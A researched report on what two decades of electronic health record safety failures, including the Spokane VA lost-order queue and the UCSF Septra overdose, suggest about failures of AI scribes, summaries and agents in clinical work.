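# What the patient-safety record of electronic health records predicts about failures of AI assistants at work

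## Health records, AI assistants and harm without a broken part

An electronic health record (EHR) is the software that hospital or clinic staff use to keep patient records, place orders and communicate. Nearly every US hospital now uses one. EHRs have prevented many errors, but they have also harmed patients, sometimes while all of the software worked as its makers intended. In those cases, the harm came from how the software changed the way doctors, nurses and pharmacists worked together. Researchers have studied this for more than twenty years, and their findings now have a second use because AI assistants are entering the same jobs. An AI assistant uses a language model (a program that learns to produce text by training on large amounts of it) to draft, summarise, answer questions or act within someone's professional work. Hospitals, law firms and software companies want to know which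 of the same failures to expect from it.

### What the software does in a working day

A hospital doctor starts the morning with a list of patients on a screen. She clicks a name to open that patient's chart, which contains diagnoses, drugs, test results and notes. To start a drug, she picks it from a menu in order entry (called CPOE in the literature), the part of the EHR where clinicians enter orders for drugs, tests and referrals. Before the order goes to the pharmacy, decision support may warn her that the patient has an allergy or that the dose is high for someone with failing kidneys. Decision support is any software that shows warnings, reminders or suggestions while a clinician works.

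On the ward, a nurse scans bar codes on the patient's wristband and the drug packet, and the software confirms that the packet matches an order for that patient. The doctor's inbox fills with test results, questions from colleagues and messages that patients send through a web portal. Before going home, the doctor writes a note on each patient. The night doctor will act on that note, and a specialist who has never met the doctor who wrote it may act on it next month.

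US hospitals adopted electronic health records (EHRs) in about a decade. *Progress on Interoperability and Ongoing Improvements* (Patel, Richwine and colleagues, 2026) reports that 9% of hospitals had an EHR in 2008, 44% in 2012, 76% in 2014 and 98% in 2018. Among physicians, the share rose from 17% in 2008 to 91% in 2024. The hospital figures count "basic" systems, which must let staff document care, place orders and view test results. *Non-federal Acute Care Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* (2026) uses a different federal measure, adoption of government-certified software, and gives 91% as early as 2012. The gap suggests that many hospitals owned certified software some years before their clinicians used it for all three tasks. Public money sped up adoption. *Guide to Reducing Unintended Consequences of Electronic Health Records* (Jones, Koppel and colleagues, 2011), a handbook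 commissioned by the US government, describes Medicare and Medicaid payments to providers that could show "meaningful use" of a certified system.

Safety was a large part of the promise of electronic health records, and most of the expected gain was to come from computerized order entry. According to *Role of computerized physician order entry systems in facilitating medication errors* (2005), hospitals widely saw order entry as the technical solution to drug-ordering errors, then the largest known source of preventable medical error in hospitals. Published studies had credited it with cutting medication errors by up to 81%. The paper also described errors that order entry made easier, and fieldwork of that kind is the source of many of the failure modes listed below.

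### The assistants now in use

AI assistants in medicine can be grouped by the job they take over. An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note for the clinician to sign. Other tools draft replies to patients' messages or summarize a long chart on one page before a visit. Chat assistants answer clinical questions. Agents carry out tasks in other systems, such as looking up information or filling in a form.

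The best recent figures for individual doctors come from the American Medical Association (AMA), which surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026. In the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% said that they use at least one AI tool in their practice. A higher number, 81%, has travelled further; O'Reilly (2026), in *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, calls it the "use rate". It adds in the 9% of physicians who were unsure which AI tools their practice offers, so 72% is the safer figure. By task, the survey gives these shares for 2024 and 2026:

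| What the assistant does | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Drafts discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Documents billing codes, charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Summarises a patient's chart | 12% | 28% |
| Drafts replies to patients' portal messages | 9% | 19% |

Makers' figures are higher. O'Reilly reports OpenEvidence's estimate that 40% of US doctors use its chat assistant for clinicians every day. That is hard to reconcile with a survey in which 39% use any tool to summarise research, even allowing for doctors who ask OpenEvidence other kinds of question. On scribes, Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that it had automated 28 million patient encounters in the latest quarter, twice as many as a year earlier.

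The hospital-level figures measure different things, so they do not form a single trend. In 2024, 31.5% of US hospitals used a language model inside their EHR, according to a survey reported by TechTarget. By June 2025, 62.6% of the US hospitals that use Epic, a leading brand of EHR, had adopted an AI scribe, according to TechTarget's *Two-thirds of Epic hospitals have adopted ambient AI tools*. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* reports that 75% of health systems had at least one AI application of any kind in 2026, up from 59% the year before, but the survey covered executives at only 120 systems.

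Agents are the newest AI tools in hospitals, and there are few good counts of their use there. Landi (2026) reported in October, in *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*, that Epic's agents can now look up information and perform tasks in other companies' applications. Hospitals can also connect agents they have built themselves. Agents are more established in software development, where Microsoft says one in three pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) on its GitHub platform now involves an agent. General office assistants are also spreading through health care. NHS England is giving Microsoft's Copilot to 505,000 clinicians and other staff.

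### A wrong order with every part working

In an invented case, a doctor on a medical ward has two charts open in two windows. Mr Hale has a clot in his leg and needs a blood thinner. Mr Boyd came in two days ago with a bleeding stomach ulcer, and a blood thinner could kill him. The phone rings while the doctor has Mr Hale's chart in front of her, and she switches to Mr Boyd's to answer the caller's question. She hangs up, enters an order for the drug and dose Mr Hale needs, and signs it without switching back, so the blood thinner is ordered for Mr Boyd.

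Decision support works. Both men take low-dose aspirin, so a warning appears that aspirin and a blood thinner together raise the risk of bleeding. The doctor expected this warning for Mr Hale and has already decided that treating his clot matters more than the risk, so she clicks past it. No warning appears about the ulcer, because a colleague described it in a typed note but never added it to the coded list of diagnoses, and the warning rules use only that list.

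The pharmacist sees a common drug at a normal dose for a man with healthy kidneys, and releases it. The ulcer is on another screen. Jones and colleagues point out that nurses or clerks who handled a paper order might have noticed a mistake, whereas an electronic order goes directly from the doctor to the pharmacy. That evening a nurse scans Mr Boyd's wristband and the packet, and they match the order. The bar-code check only compares the bedside with the order, so they would match even if the doctor had meant to order something else. Mr Boyd asks what the new tablet is for. The nurse, an hour into her shift, tells him that it prevents clots, which is a common reason for a tablet in hospital.

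Meanwhile, Mr Hale goes untreated. The doctor wrote in his chart that she had started treatment, so the night doctor who reads her note has no reason to look further. Five people could have caught the mistake: the doctor, the pharmacist, the nurse, the night doctor and Mr Boyd. Each had a decent reason to believe that someone else's step had already ruled out a mistake.

A component fault is a failure of one part to do what its specification requires, such as a crash or a wrong calculation. If order entry had filed the drug under Mr Boyd while showing Mr Hale's name on the screen, that would have been a component fault, and an engineer could have reproduced and repaired it. The ward incident was an interaction failure, meaning harm or risk that arises from how software, people, tasks and organisation fit together, with no part necessarily broken. The order screen, the warning rules and the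 scanner would each pass if tested separately. *A Sociotechnical Systems Framework for the Application of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the same thinking to AI in health care. It treats AI as one element of a larger system and recommends that designers consider the whole work system and the clinical workflow.

Component faults and interaction failures are somewhat harder to separate with language models. When an AI scribe writes down a symptom that the patient never mentioned, that is a component fault, because the scribe has failed at its own task. But the clinician is supposed to catch such mistakes before signing. If a doctor signs without reading, because the last two hundred drafts were fine and the next patient is waiting, the harm is also an interaction failure.

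### Ten failure modes

The interaction failures that researchers have found in EHRs fall into ten recurring patterns, or failure modes.

| Failure mode | What happens | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong selection | Someone chooses the wrong patient, drug, dose or file from a screen | A doctor clicks the name just above the one she wanted |
| Fragmented view | Facts that people must see together sit on separate screens or systems | The drug list is on one tab and the kidney results are on another |
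| Lost handoff | An order, message or result goes where nobody is looking, and the sender believes it arrived | A test result lands in the inbox of a doctor who left the hospital last week |
| Ignored warnings | Staff dismiss alerts by habit because most of them are irrelevant | A pharmacist closes the morning's thirtieth alert unread |
| Workaround | Staff get work done in an unofficial way that bypasses the software's intended steps | A nurse scans a spare wristband at the desk because the scanner's cable does not reach the bed |
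| Copied error | Staff or software carry a mistake in the record into later notes and decisions | A mistaken penicillin allergy turns up in every note for ten years |
| Over-reliance | People accept what the software shows or drafts without the check that should catch its errors | A doctor signs a drafted letter after reading its first line |
| Displaced conversation | Software replaces a talk between colleagues in which they used to notice errors | Nobody phones the ward any more, so the nurse never asks "isn't he the one with the ulcer?" |
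| Silent change | An update or new setting alters the software's behaviour without its users knowing | A menu's default dose changes overnight |
| Skill loss | People lose the ability to do the task, or to notice errors, when the software does it for them | During a system outage, a young doctor cannot recall a standard dose |

One case can contain several failure modes. Mr Boyd's began with a wrong selection, and a fragmented view hid the ulcer from the pharmacist. The nurse relied on a match that could not answer the question she needed to ask, and a conversation that might have exposed the mistake never took place. The aspirin warning is a less clear example of an ignored warning, because the doctor read it and dismissed it for a reason that applied to another patient.

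### From an old record to a new tool

Nobody has twenty years of experience with AI scribes, but the EHR record is still worth consulting because interaction failures arise from working conditions, such as two open charts, a hurried reader or a check that everyone assumes someone else has made. Those conditions can remain after the software that first exposed them is replaced. Researchers dispute how far the record carries over. The answer varies by tool and failure mode, depending on whether the new tool does the same job, relies on the same human check and leaves the same trace when it fails.

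Suppose the doctor with two open charts tells an agent to "start him on a blood thinner", and the agent prepares the order in whichever chart is on top. The agent does the job that order entry did. Safety still depends on her reading the patient's name before she signs, and a mistake still leaves an ordinary signed order in the wrong chart. We can therefore predict fairly confidently from the EHR record that some orders will go into the wrong chart. If the agent sends orders without waiting for her signature, she no longer checks the name first. Evidence about how often doctors misread a screen is then little help in predicting how often the agent will pick the wrong chart, but it is still a good reason to doubt that the pharmacist and the nurse would notice.

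Errors can leave different evidence even when the task and the way it is checked stay the same. Doctors have long pasted old notes into new ones, mistakes included, and an AI summary can also carry an old mistake forward. A computer can find pasted text because it matches its source word for word, but a summary rewords the mistake. Hospitals should expect copied errors from both, but a search for matching text will miss those in the summaries.

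The long experience with EHR warnings has little bearing on a chat assistant that shows no alerts, because its users have none to ignore. It is more relevant to an agent that asks its user's permission before every step, since a person who has approved forty harmless requests in a row is in much the same position as a pharmacist facing a thirtieth alert.

Even a close match on job, check and trace helps predict only what kind of failure will occur, not how often. An assistant may make fewer mistakes than the software or person it replaces, and that accuracy may give people less reason to check it. Error rates are also hard to compare because they depend heavily on what reviewers count as an error. One reviewer may count every missing detail in a note, while another counts only those that could hurt the patient.

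An issue brief from AHRQ, the US agency for research on health-care quality, makes a similar argument from aviation. It compares clinicians who use AI with airline pilots in the 1970s and 1980s, when autopilots changed the pilot's task from flying to monitoring. Pilots missed warnings, trusted the automation too much and lost manual skill, until research, redesign and training reduced these problems. The comparison is strongest for human review, because a doctor who signs AI drafts is also monitoring work she used to do herself. It is weaker for detecting errors, because an instrument shows within seconds that a plane has strayed from its altitude, while a wrong sentence in a chart can go unnoticed for years.

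Once AI assistants are in use, evidence can replace some of the prediction. A recurrence grade rates the evidence that a failure mode from the EHR record has returned with AI assistants, not how often the failure happens or how much harm it does. The top grade, "seen in practice", requires that someone has documented the failure in real work, for example in an incident report, a system log or an observer's notes. "Seen in tests only" means that the failure has appeared in an experiment, such as one where researchers plant an error in a draft and count the clinicians who miss it, but nobody has yet documented it in real work.

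"Argued only" means that the mechanism makes a recurrence plausible but no one has observed one. Opinion alone cannot raise a failure above this grade, however many people share it. In the AMA survey, 70% of physicians were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cost today's students and trainees their skills, and 28% had the same concern about themselves. Those answers are evidence only of what doctors expect, so on their own they could not raise the grade for skill loss. The last grade, "weakened", applies when the evidence points against a recurrence, either because the assistant removes the condition that caused the failure or because researchers looked for the failure and found little of it. For example, a summary that reliably put the drug list and the kidney results on one page would weaken the case that failures caused by fragmented views will recur.

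## Single incidents reconstructed step by step

Interaction failures are easiest to understand by reconstructing a single case. An investigator follows one patient's care from the first keystroke to the injury and asks what each person saw on the screen, what they concluded from it, and why the next safeguard didn't catch the error. The work is slow and requires access to the staff, the logs and the software. Investigators have examined three health-record cases this closely. These cases provide a standard for judging accounts of incidents with AI assistants, which are much less detailed.

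### Potassium on top of potassium

Doctors give potassium chloride to patients with low blood potassium. Too much can stop the heart, and failing kidneys clear it slowly, so a doctor should see a recent blood result before ordering more. Horský, Kuperman and Patel (2005), in *Comprehensive Analysis of a Medication Dosing Error Related to CPOE*, reconstructed a case in which that check went wrong for an elderly patient with kidney failure. Over about two days, the patient received more than three times the maximum allowable dose through a vein, according to Healthcare IT News' *IT no cure-all for prescription errors*. The hospital, New York Presbyterian in New York City, had built its own order entry software.

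The first doctor saw a low potassium result, correctly concluded that the patient needed more potassium, and ordered it. The doctor then decided to add potassium to a drip that was meant to stop after a set volume, but entered that limit as a typed comment. The order looked complete, and a person reading it would have understood the comment, but the software did not act on it, so the drip kept running past the intended volume.

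The next day a second doctor took over and saw low potassium in the blood results. The sample had been taken before the first doctor's treatment, but the results screen made this easy to miss. The second doctor concluded that the patient was still low on potassium and ordered more while the drip was still running. The order-entry system did not check the new order against the running drip or the age of the blood test, so it accepted the order without a warning.

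The researchers used the software's usage logs, interviews with the clinicians, and the ordering screens. The logs gave the time and content of every order. Taken alone, they make the second doctor look careless for ordering potassium for a patient who was already getting too much. The interviews supplied the clinicians' reasons, but on their own they might suggest that a poor handover between two doctors was to blame. Interviews also miss some errors, because someone who misread the date on a result does not know it and cannot report it. The researchers therefore inspected the ordering screens for places where a competent user could go wrong.

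When Horský and colleagues compared the three sources, the account changed from one doctor's mistake to a chain of events. They found four contributing problems: a confusing display of laboratory results, ordering screens that were hard to use, gaps in training, and weak safeguards in the software. They argue that no method confined to people alone or to software alone would have found the cause. The argument is convincing for this case, since the second doctor's order makes sense only to someone who knows both what the doctor believed and what the screen displayed. But people who inspect a screen after a disaster know where to look, and almost any screen has flaws if they look hard enough. We also cannot learn from the paper how many doctors had used the same screens safely.

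The researchers recommended a new screen layout, new alerts, different training and changes to the riskiest ordering steps. The lead researcher, Jan Horský, told Healthcare IT News that the hospital had since adopted every recommendation. Another hospital had ended a run of potassium errors in the 1990s by revising its ordering screens, so this kind of repair can work.

### Eleven thousand orders in a queue nobody watched

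The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs the country's largest integrated health system. In October 2020, its hospital in Spokane, Washington, became the first to replace the department's old EHR with a commercial one from Cerner, which Oracle bought in 2022. The fullest account of what followed is *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events* (2022), by the VA Office of Inspector General, the department's own watchdog. Its inspectors interviewed VA and Cerner staff and reviewed emails, briefings and spreadsheets.

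A doctor who ordered a scan or a follow-up visit had to pick a location from a drop-down list. Cerner had matched, or "mapped", certain kinds of order to certain locations, but the list offered every location in the hospital, matched or not. If the doctor picked an unmatched one, the software accepted the signature and appeared to have sent the order, but put it in a holding list called the "unknown queue". The doctor never learned of this, and the intended clinic never received the order.

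In the most serious case the inspectors describe, a psychiatrist saw a homeless veteran in his sixties who had recently screened positive for suicide risk but denied suicidal thoughts at the appointment. The psychiatrist restarted his antidepressants and ordered a follow-up visit in four weeks. The software accepted the order, so the psychiatrist had good reason to expect that a scheduler would arrange the visit. But the order never reached the schedulers, and nothing showed them that it had been written. Six weeks after the appointment, the veteran called a crisis line from a park with a plan to harm himself with a razor. He agreed to let the call handler send emergency services, and a hospital admitted him.

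VA's old software alerted the doctor to an invalid order and would not accept the signature. The new software replaced that check with a queue, which protects patients only if somebody empties it.

Patients exposed the problem by asking about radiology appointments that nobody had scheduled. On October 28, four days after the switch, a radiology technician sent Cerner a trouble ticket about lost orders. The next day Cerner's service desk found more than 2,000 of them. Staff had retyped these orders from the old system into the new one during the changeover. By June 2021 the queue had received 8,531 radiology requests and 2,512 requests for other services.

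VA clinicians began a review that month to see whether the delays had hurt anyone. They first graded each event by its effect on the patient.

| Grade | VA's definition | Events found | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Lasting loss of function or disfigurement, or a need for surgery or inpatient care | 2 | The homeless veteran, whom a hospital admitted |
| Moderate | A longer hospital stay or a higher level of care | 52 | A man who never got his compression stockings needed urgent care for swollen legs |
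| Minor | No injury, no longer stay and no higher level of care | 95 | A patient with uncontrolled diabetes waited 14 months for an appointment |

VA then scored the queue itself as a hazard. Besides severity and frequency, it rated how hard the problem was to detect, a scale it added for faults in health software. VA rated the queue as major in severity, frequent, and very difficult to detect.

Almost two thirds of the 149 events were minor, which VA defines as causing the patient no injury. The total does not count every harm, because the reviewers assessed 1,286 events, far fewer than the 11,000 orders that had gone astray. The inspectors did not check VA's data independently. The strongest evidence about the cause is that the 1,286 orders in the first review came from 273 clinicians, too many for the problem to be explained by one careless doctor or a handful of badly trained ones.

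VA's leaders disputed much of this. Nextgov's *Routing Gap in VA Health Software Led to Patient Harm, Watchdog Says* quotes Deputy Secretary Donald Remy, who called the queue "inartfully named" and argued that it preserved badly addressed orders for review. In his formal reply to the inspectors, he wrote that the main reason an order goes unfulfilled is human error. The inspectors answered that the design let doctors sign an invalid order and then showed them that it had succeeded. But they changed their draft's description of the queue from a "dysfunction" to an "element" and accepted that it works as Cerner intended. That fits an interaction failure, though the case is borderline, because offering doctors locations that Cerner had not matched is close to a configuration fault.

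Cerner had known about the queue for years. Its customers had discussed problems with it on the company's help forum since at least 2014, and a Cerner leader told the inspectors that all of its clients have one. The inspectors found no evidence that the company gave VA usable information about it before the switch. After they circulated a draft report, Cerner produced a document asserting that a VA leader had approved the queue in January 2020. That leader and the leader's supervisor both said they had not known about it before the switch, and VA could not produce the email said to record the approval. Even if someone did approve the queue, the doctors and schedulers who depended on that setting were not told about it.

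Repairs came slowly. Cerner removed the unmatched locations in September 2021 and added a warning for doctors in February 2022, but VA staff could not produce their own list of stranded orders until March 2022. On June 23, 2022, VA's project leaders told the inspectors that the work was complete and that the queue held 28 orders on average. The inspectors had found 522 that morning, across six medical centres. In *Statement of Deputy Inspector General David Case* (2022), Case told a House subcommittee a month later that Oracle Cerner's own leaders had confirmed that further updates were needed. Of its two recommendations, the VA Office of Inspector General reports that it closed the one on why Cerner had not informed VA as "not implemented" in September 2022, and the one on fixing the queue as implemented in February 2023.

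VA halted further installations in April 2023, except at a hospital it shares with the Defense Department. It planned to resume in 2026 with four hospitals in Michigan and to reach thirteen sites within the year. The inspectors had warned that every new site would need staff to watch the queue.

### Thirty-nine pills in San Francisco

In 2013 a boy with a rare genetic disease came into the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), for a routine colonoscopy. That night he was due one tablet of Septra, a common antibiotic he took regularly, but he swallowed more than 38. Robert Wachter, a senior doctor at UCSF, built his book *The Digital Doctor* around the case. In UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), he describes it as an error in a "completely wired environment", at a hospital with the best computer system money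 could buy.

Retellings disagree on some figures. The order was for 38.5 tablets, as The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016) reports. Wachter and others often round this to 39, which is where "39-fold overdose" comes from. The boy was 16, but the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015) gives his age as 12, apparently by mistake.

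The strange number of tablets came from a mistaken unit. In Wachter's account, the hospital dosed small patients by weight, so the order form took doses in milligrams per kilogram. The calculated dose did not match any tablet, and a pharmacist asked the doctor to change it to the ordinary 160-milligram one. She typed 160, but the form was still set to milligrams per kilogram, so the software multiplied 160 by the boy's weight, about 38.5 kilograms, and got roughly 6,160 milligrams. At 160 milligrams per tablet, that was about 38.5 tablets, the same number as his weight in kilograms.

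The doctor believed she had ordered one tablet, as she intended. When an overdose warning appeared, she dismissed it, as clinicians at the hospital often did with the many warnings they saw. The order then returned to the pharmacist, who saw the 160 he was expecting. He also got a warning and dismissed it. A dispensing robot packed the tablets, whereas a human technician would have had to count out 38 for one boy's evening dose and might have stopped to ask why.

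The nurse had the best chance of catching the mistake, because she was holding the pills. She noticed how many there were, enough to fill half a cup according to WGBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016). She scanned the packets, and the bar-code system confirmed the dose because it matched the order for 38.5 tablets. She could have asked a colleague, but she went ahead. When Wachter later asked what she had been thinking, she said she had thought what a good kid the patient was to take them all, and then she began to cry.

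The Hospitalist reports that the boy raised the alarm himself, complaining of anxiety, some confusion and tingling so strong that he felt numb all over. Hours after the dose he had a major seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

This reconstruction is useful because it details what people believed at each step. The pharmacist and the nurse each took the approval before theirs as evidence that the dose was right, though every approval rested on the same wrong order. The checks were therefore close to a single check, made by the doctor and trusted by everybody after her. However, the account relies heavily on what people remembered after learning that they had nearly killed a child, and Wachter was a senior figure at the hospital with a broader argument to make about medicine's rush to computers. His conclusion that the same error could happen anywhere is fair if it means that no hospital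 is immune. The case cannot support his further argument, in The Hospitalist, that federal money digitised medicine too fast, because a slow rollout could have produced the same form with the same unit.

### Why there are so few AI cases of this kind

The closest AI incident so far comes from a press report. In July 2025 *Fortune* reported that a patient in London had been invited to a diabetic eye screening although he did not have diabetes. An AI tool that summarises medical documents for his general practice had produced a summary that listed diabetes, suspected heart disease, several drugs and the address of a hospital that does not exist. A representative of the National Health Service (NHS) said that a member of staff had spotted the errors and begun a corrected version, but got distracted and saved the original by mistake. The representative called it a one-off case of human error.

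If that explanation is right, the tool's fabrication was a component fault, and the human check caught it. The harm came when somebody then saved the wrong one of two versions, a familiar kind of wrong selection. The screening service acted on the diagnosis in the record, as it should, so the mistake also became a copied error.

The explanation leaves out most of what Horský and colleagues would have wanted to know, including which document the tool was summarising, whether the screen made it easy to tell a corrected summary from an uncorrected one, and whether anyone searched the practice's other summaries for similar inventions. The last omission matters most, because a practice can only call an error a one-off after looking for others. Cerner's service desk also started with a single lost order, and by the next day it had found 2,000.

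As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an investigation of an AI incident in health care that combines logs, interviews and inspection of the screens. This is partly because such investigations take time, and hospitals have used AI scribes and summaries widely only since about 2024. The book on the San Francisco overdose came out two years after the event, and the inspectors' report on Spokane came 21 months after the switch.

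Access is a larger obstacle. Horský and colleagues could study software that the hospital had written itself, and the VA inspectors had legal authority to question people. Even so, two of the four Cerner employees the inspectors approached did not respond until the inspectors had sent VA a draft. A general practice that buys an AI tool has less leverage than a federal watchdog and may have no logs of its own.

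The evidence can also be lost. To reconstruct a bad AI summary, an investigator needs the input, the unedited draft, the version the clinician signed and the version of the model that wrote the draft. If the vendor keeps only the signed note, the investigator has nothing equivalent to the log that was so useful in New York. If the model has since been updated, it may not repeat the error when someone tries to reproduce it.

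A clinician who signs a false AI draft becomes responsible for the note, and the hospital can record the incident as a documentation mistake without mentioning AI. The NHS representative's phrase "human error" has the same effect, as did VA's answer to the inspectors. Once the last person involved has accepted the blame, nothing obliges a manager to investigate the software.

Finally, many AI errors give nobody a reason to complain. Patients in Spokane were waiting for scans and asked about them, but a patient whose chart wrongly lists a disease has no similar reason to ask. The London patient found out only because the false diagnosis triggered a letter.

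*Health Information Technology–Related Loss of Central Surveillance Data* (Jabin, 2026) describes a heart intensive care unit whose central monitoring system lost its server connection twice on January 18, 2026, at about 11 a.m. and 1 p.m. Staff noticed at 4 p.m., when they tried to look back at the recordings. The cause was a component fault, and no AI was involved. Jabin classified the incident under five schemes and each time attributed it to the system, with no unsafe act by frontline staff. However, all five classifications relied on the same short written report, without interviews or screens, so their agreement adds little. One useful detail in the report is that no alarm told the unit that recording had stopped. Spokane's schedulers were in the same position, since a screen showing no alerts looked to them like a day without problems.

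### A mechanism without a rate

A reconstruction can establish how a failure happens and show which safeguards depend on each other. In the San Francisco case, a bar-code scan passed an absurd dose, so scanning does not reliably catch such doses. For a hospital deciding where to put a new check, one well-described case may be more useful than a large count of errors with no explanation of how they happened.

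A reconstruction of a single incident cannot establish how often the failure happens. Investigators pick cases because they are dramatic, and Wachter calls the overdose "one remarkable error". His account does not include how many doctors typed a dose into that form with the wrong unit and noticed in time. The Spokane case comes closer to a rate than the others, but its count of 11,000 lost orders is given without the total number of orders, so the share that was lost is unknown.

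VA's leaders raised a version of this objection when they asked for a comparison with unfulfilled orders in the old system. The inspectors refused, saying that the old software did not let doctors sign invalid orders. That answers the objection for orders lost this way, but the old system may have lost orders in other ways, such as a scheduler overlooking a request, so it remains unclear whether patients were safer before. Two of the researchers who described these failures in most detail thought that computers had made care safer overall. Horský told Healthcare IT News that order entry had proved its value, and Wachter told UCSF that patients are far safer with computers than without them. Collections of incident reports and system logs can give a better idea of how common failures are, but they usually lack the detail that makes these three cases understandable.

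The failure modes that these cases document fall unevenly between the two kinds of software.

| Failure mode | Health-record incidents | AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong selection | San Francisco: the doctor entered 160 under the wrong unit | London: someone saved the uncorrected summary |
| Fragmented view | New York: a doctor saw an old result without the treatment that had followed it | No investigated case |
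| Lost handoff | Spokane: orders went to a queue that clinic staff could not see | No investigated case |
| Ignored warnings | San Francisco: the doctor and the pharmacist both passed an overdose warning | No investigated case |
| Over-reliance | San Francisco: the nurse trusted the scan over the pile of pills | Doubtful: the reviewer in London spotted the errors |
| Copied error | Not a feature of these three cases | London: a false diagnosis led to a screening invitation |

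For AI assistants, wrong selection and copied error qualify as "seen in practice", though the evidence for both is one press report and the service's own explanation. The gaps in the right-hand column are weak evidence of safety. VA learned of its queue because a technician reported a lost order and a service desk then searched for others. Nothing published suggests that anyone has searched a hospital's AI summaries in the same way after finding a bad one.

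## What observers and interviewers found

Fieldworkers study ordinary days instead of working backwards from an injury, as a reconstruction does. A researcher follows a nurse on a drug round, or interviews a doctor after a shift, and records how people actually use the software. Most of what fieldworkers see harms nobody. They find habits that staff have stopped noticing, shortcuts that staff would never report and, now and then, conditions that could lead to an overdose.

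### Twenty-two kinds of error risk in one hospital

The best-known fieldwork on order entry took place between 2002 and 2004 at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, a 750-bed teaching hospital. The sociologist Ross Koppel began by interviewing house staff (doctors in training) about stress and the sources of prescribing errors. His team had not expected the ordering software to be one of those sources, according to *Role of computerized physician order entry systems in facilitating medication errors*, which he published with six colleagues in 2005.

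The team then held five focus groups and brought the number of interviews to 32 by adding nurses, senior doctors and managers. It also shadowed 16 clinicians and watched three pharmacists check orders. It wrote the survey questions on order entry only after this work, so the questionnaire could ask about problems that nobody had thought of at the start. The 261 house staff who answered were 88% of those who regularly entered drug orders.

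The result was a list of 22 kinds of error risk, one of which concerned the doses on the order screen. House staff often used the screen to look up drugs they rarely prescribed, and some assumed the smallest dose listed was the lowest effective dose. The numbers were correct, but they showed the units the pharmacy bought and stored. If patients usually needed 20 or 30 milligrams but the pharmacy stocked 10-milligram units, the screen showed 10, and some doctors ordered 10. In the previous three months, 73% of house staff had used the display to work out a low dose.

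Some patients got doubled doses because ordering a drug and cancelling one were separate tasks. To change a dose, a doctor had to enter the new order and then find and cancel the old one, in a list that could take up 20 screens for a single patient. If the doctor missed the old order, the patient got both. Among house staff, 51% had left a drug running for several hours because they could not see the whole list, and 22% said this happened at least a few times a week.

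Antibiotics could stop without anyone deciding to stop them. A specialist generally approved them for three days at a time, and on the second day a reminder sticker went on the patient's paper chart. This had worked when everybody used the paper chart, but doctors now ordered drugs on the computer and mostly read the electronic chart, so they missed the sticker and the treatment lapsed. A colleague who noticed the gap could not tell whether it was deliberate, and some gaps went on indefinitely. Over three months, 83% of house staff saw at least one gap.

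The fourth risk was ordering for the wrong patient. The software listed patients alphabetically in small type, instead of by room or medical team, so similar names appeared next to each other. Some later screens did not show the patient's name. Of the house staff, 55% had had trouble telling which patient they were ordering for, and 23% had this trouble at least a few times a week.

Interviewers also learned of a change in doctors' behavior that could not be seen in the screen design. The software displayed allergy warnings only after a doctor had placed the order, and house staff said this encouraged them to leave allergy checks to the pharmacists.

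The paper's abstract reports that three quarters of the house staff had observed each of these risks, and concludes that they occur weekly or more often. But in the paper's table, the share who had encountered a given risk at all in three months ranged from 51% to 92%. For only one of the eight risks, trouble with non-standard orders, did more than half report encountering it a few times a week. The figures also rely on doctors' memories, and the team did not count injuries. Pharmacists reviewed every order and rejected about 4%.

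### An old system in one building

Objections came within days. Eclipsys, which made the software, said that the team had studied a first-generation product in a single setting. *Technology can cause medication errors, study finds* (Chin, 2005) reports that the system dated from the late 1960s, Eclipsys had stopped selling it in the late 1990s and the hospital had replaced it in 2004. David Bates, a Boston doctor whose research had favoured order entry, told Chin that the researchers had not measured whether it raised or lowered the error rate.

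Koppel agreed that many newer systems lacked these particular flaws, but said he had seen the same dynamics in hospitals that used them. California Healthline's *CPOE study draws strong reaction from medical IT community* reports his reply to criticism of the software's age, which was that the hospital had updated it just months before the study. eWeek's *Health IT Should Accept Criticism* reports that he could not recall a single improvement during the study. If both reports are right, the software was less outdated than its critics suggested, and its flaws remained throughout the two years researchers spent documenting them.

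The system's age makes the percentages a weaker guide to newer software, since a screen that always showed the patient's name would presumably have caused less confusion. Its age casts much less doubt on the mechanisms behind the errors. The 2013 San Francisco overdose happened on far newer software, after a form's unit setting misled a competent doctor in much the same way that the dose list misled doctors in Philadelphia.

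Bates's point is harder to answer. The study did not compare computerized ordering with paper ordering, so it could not show which was safer, a limitation already stated in the paper. Bates (2005), in *Computerized physician order entry and medication errors*, still calls such studies important and finds this one valuable because it examined a commercial product, the type most US hospitals were using, while much earlier research had covered software that hospitals wrote for themselves.

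### Errors at the screen and errors between people

*Some Unintended Consequences of Information Technology in Health Care* (Ash, Berg and Coiera, 2004) had already divided the errors seen in separate fieldwork in the United States, the Netherlands and Australia into two groups. Errors of entering and retrieving information happen when one person uses the software. For example, a doctor whom colleagues keep interrupting clicks on the name next to the right one, or loses track of a case because the software splits it into separate boxes. Errors of communication and coordination happen between people, when software is designed as if work followed a fixed sequence of steps and typing something in were the same as telling somebody.

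In Philadelphia, the alphabetical patient list led to errors at the screen, while the unseen antibiotic sticker was a failure of communication between people. Clearer type and the patient's name on every screen would have helped with the list, but redesigning the order screen would not have helped with the sticker unless somebody had also noticed that the reminder was on paper. An AI assistant that lets a doctor dictate an order in ordinary words might remove many errors caused by menus and boxes, but the nurse might still not know that the order exists.

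The 2004 paper did not estimate how often any of this happened, but the next project tried to. In *Types of Unintended Consequences Related to Computerized Provider Order Entry* (2006), Campbell, Sittig and colleagues started with 79 examples of trouble, most of them from a panel of experts. They grouped the written examples into piles and named the piles, a method called a card sort. They revised the piles as they added 245 more examples from fieldwork at five hospitals that had introduced order entry successfully.

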